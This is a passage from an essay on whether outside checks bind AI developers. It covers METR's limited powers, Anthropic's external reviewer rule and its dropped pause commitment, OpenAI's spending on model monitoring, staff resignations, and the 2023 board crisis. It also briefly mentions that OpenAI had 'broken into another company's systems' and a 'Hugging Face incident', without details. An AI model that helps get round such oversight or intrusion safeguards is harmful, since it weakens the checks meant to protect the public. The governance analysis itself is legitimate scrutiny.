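Anthropic compares the METR staff with examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner belongs to a regulator that can order the bank to stop. METR can publish a warning but has to rely on others to act on it. In the benefits agency's terms, METR does part of Nair's job but has no one in Bello's role to report to, unless the company's own executives fill it.

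Anthropic's policy contains a second outside check. If a Risk Report covers a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and the company has removed information a safety researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). In November the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so this rule should now apply to any heavily redacted report. But the reviewer gets the report around the same time as the board, after the executives have decided, and has 30 days to respond. Anthropic says it hopes the review will be finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

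### Whether a company will stop itself

The companies can point to sacrifices they have made. OpenAI held back its largest run, and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These sacrifices suggest that OpenAI cares about more than speed, although it had just broken into another company's systems and needed to restore its reputation.

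Anthropic's case is harder to judge because it has loosened its own promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this unilateral commitment. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its writer's personal view, says the old promise was never as firm as people thought, since the company could always revise the policy.

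The argument for the change is that if one company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The argument has merit, but it makes the decision to stop depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know this, so an executive who wants to continue can nearly always believe that a rival is close behind.

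Critics regard the rewrite as proof that a company will not bind itself when it matters. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. The signers included safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they do not all want the same remedy.

Some of the criticism comes from former employees. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down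 when necessary. Two resignations cannot show what most staff think, but the person who writes the safety reports is well placed to see whether they influence decisions. Robinson might have had less reason to leave if he had been able to delay a release.

Even the existence of a safety team can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind its catastrophic-risk assessments in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. A public chart naming the head of preparedness and their deputy would have made the question easy to settle.

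The board is supposed to be the last resort. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and five days later he was back in charge with a mostly new board. The dispute was not about one particular release, and the board had explained itself badly, but directors who now consider reversing a launch know what happened to their predecessors.
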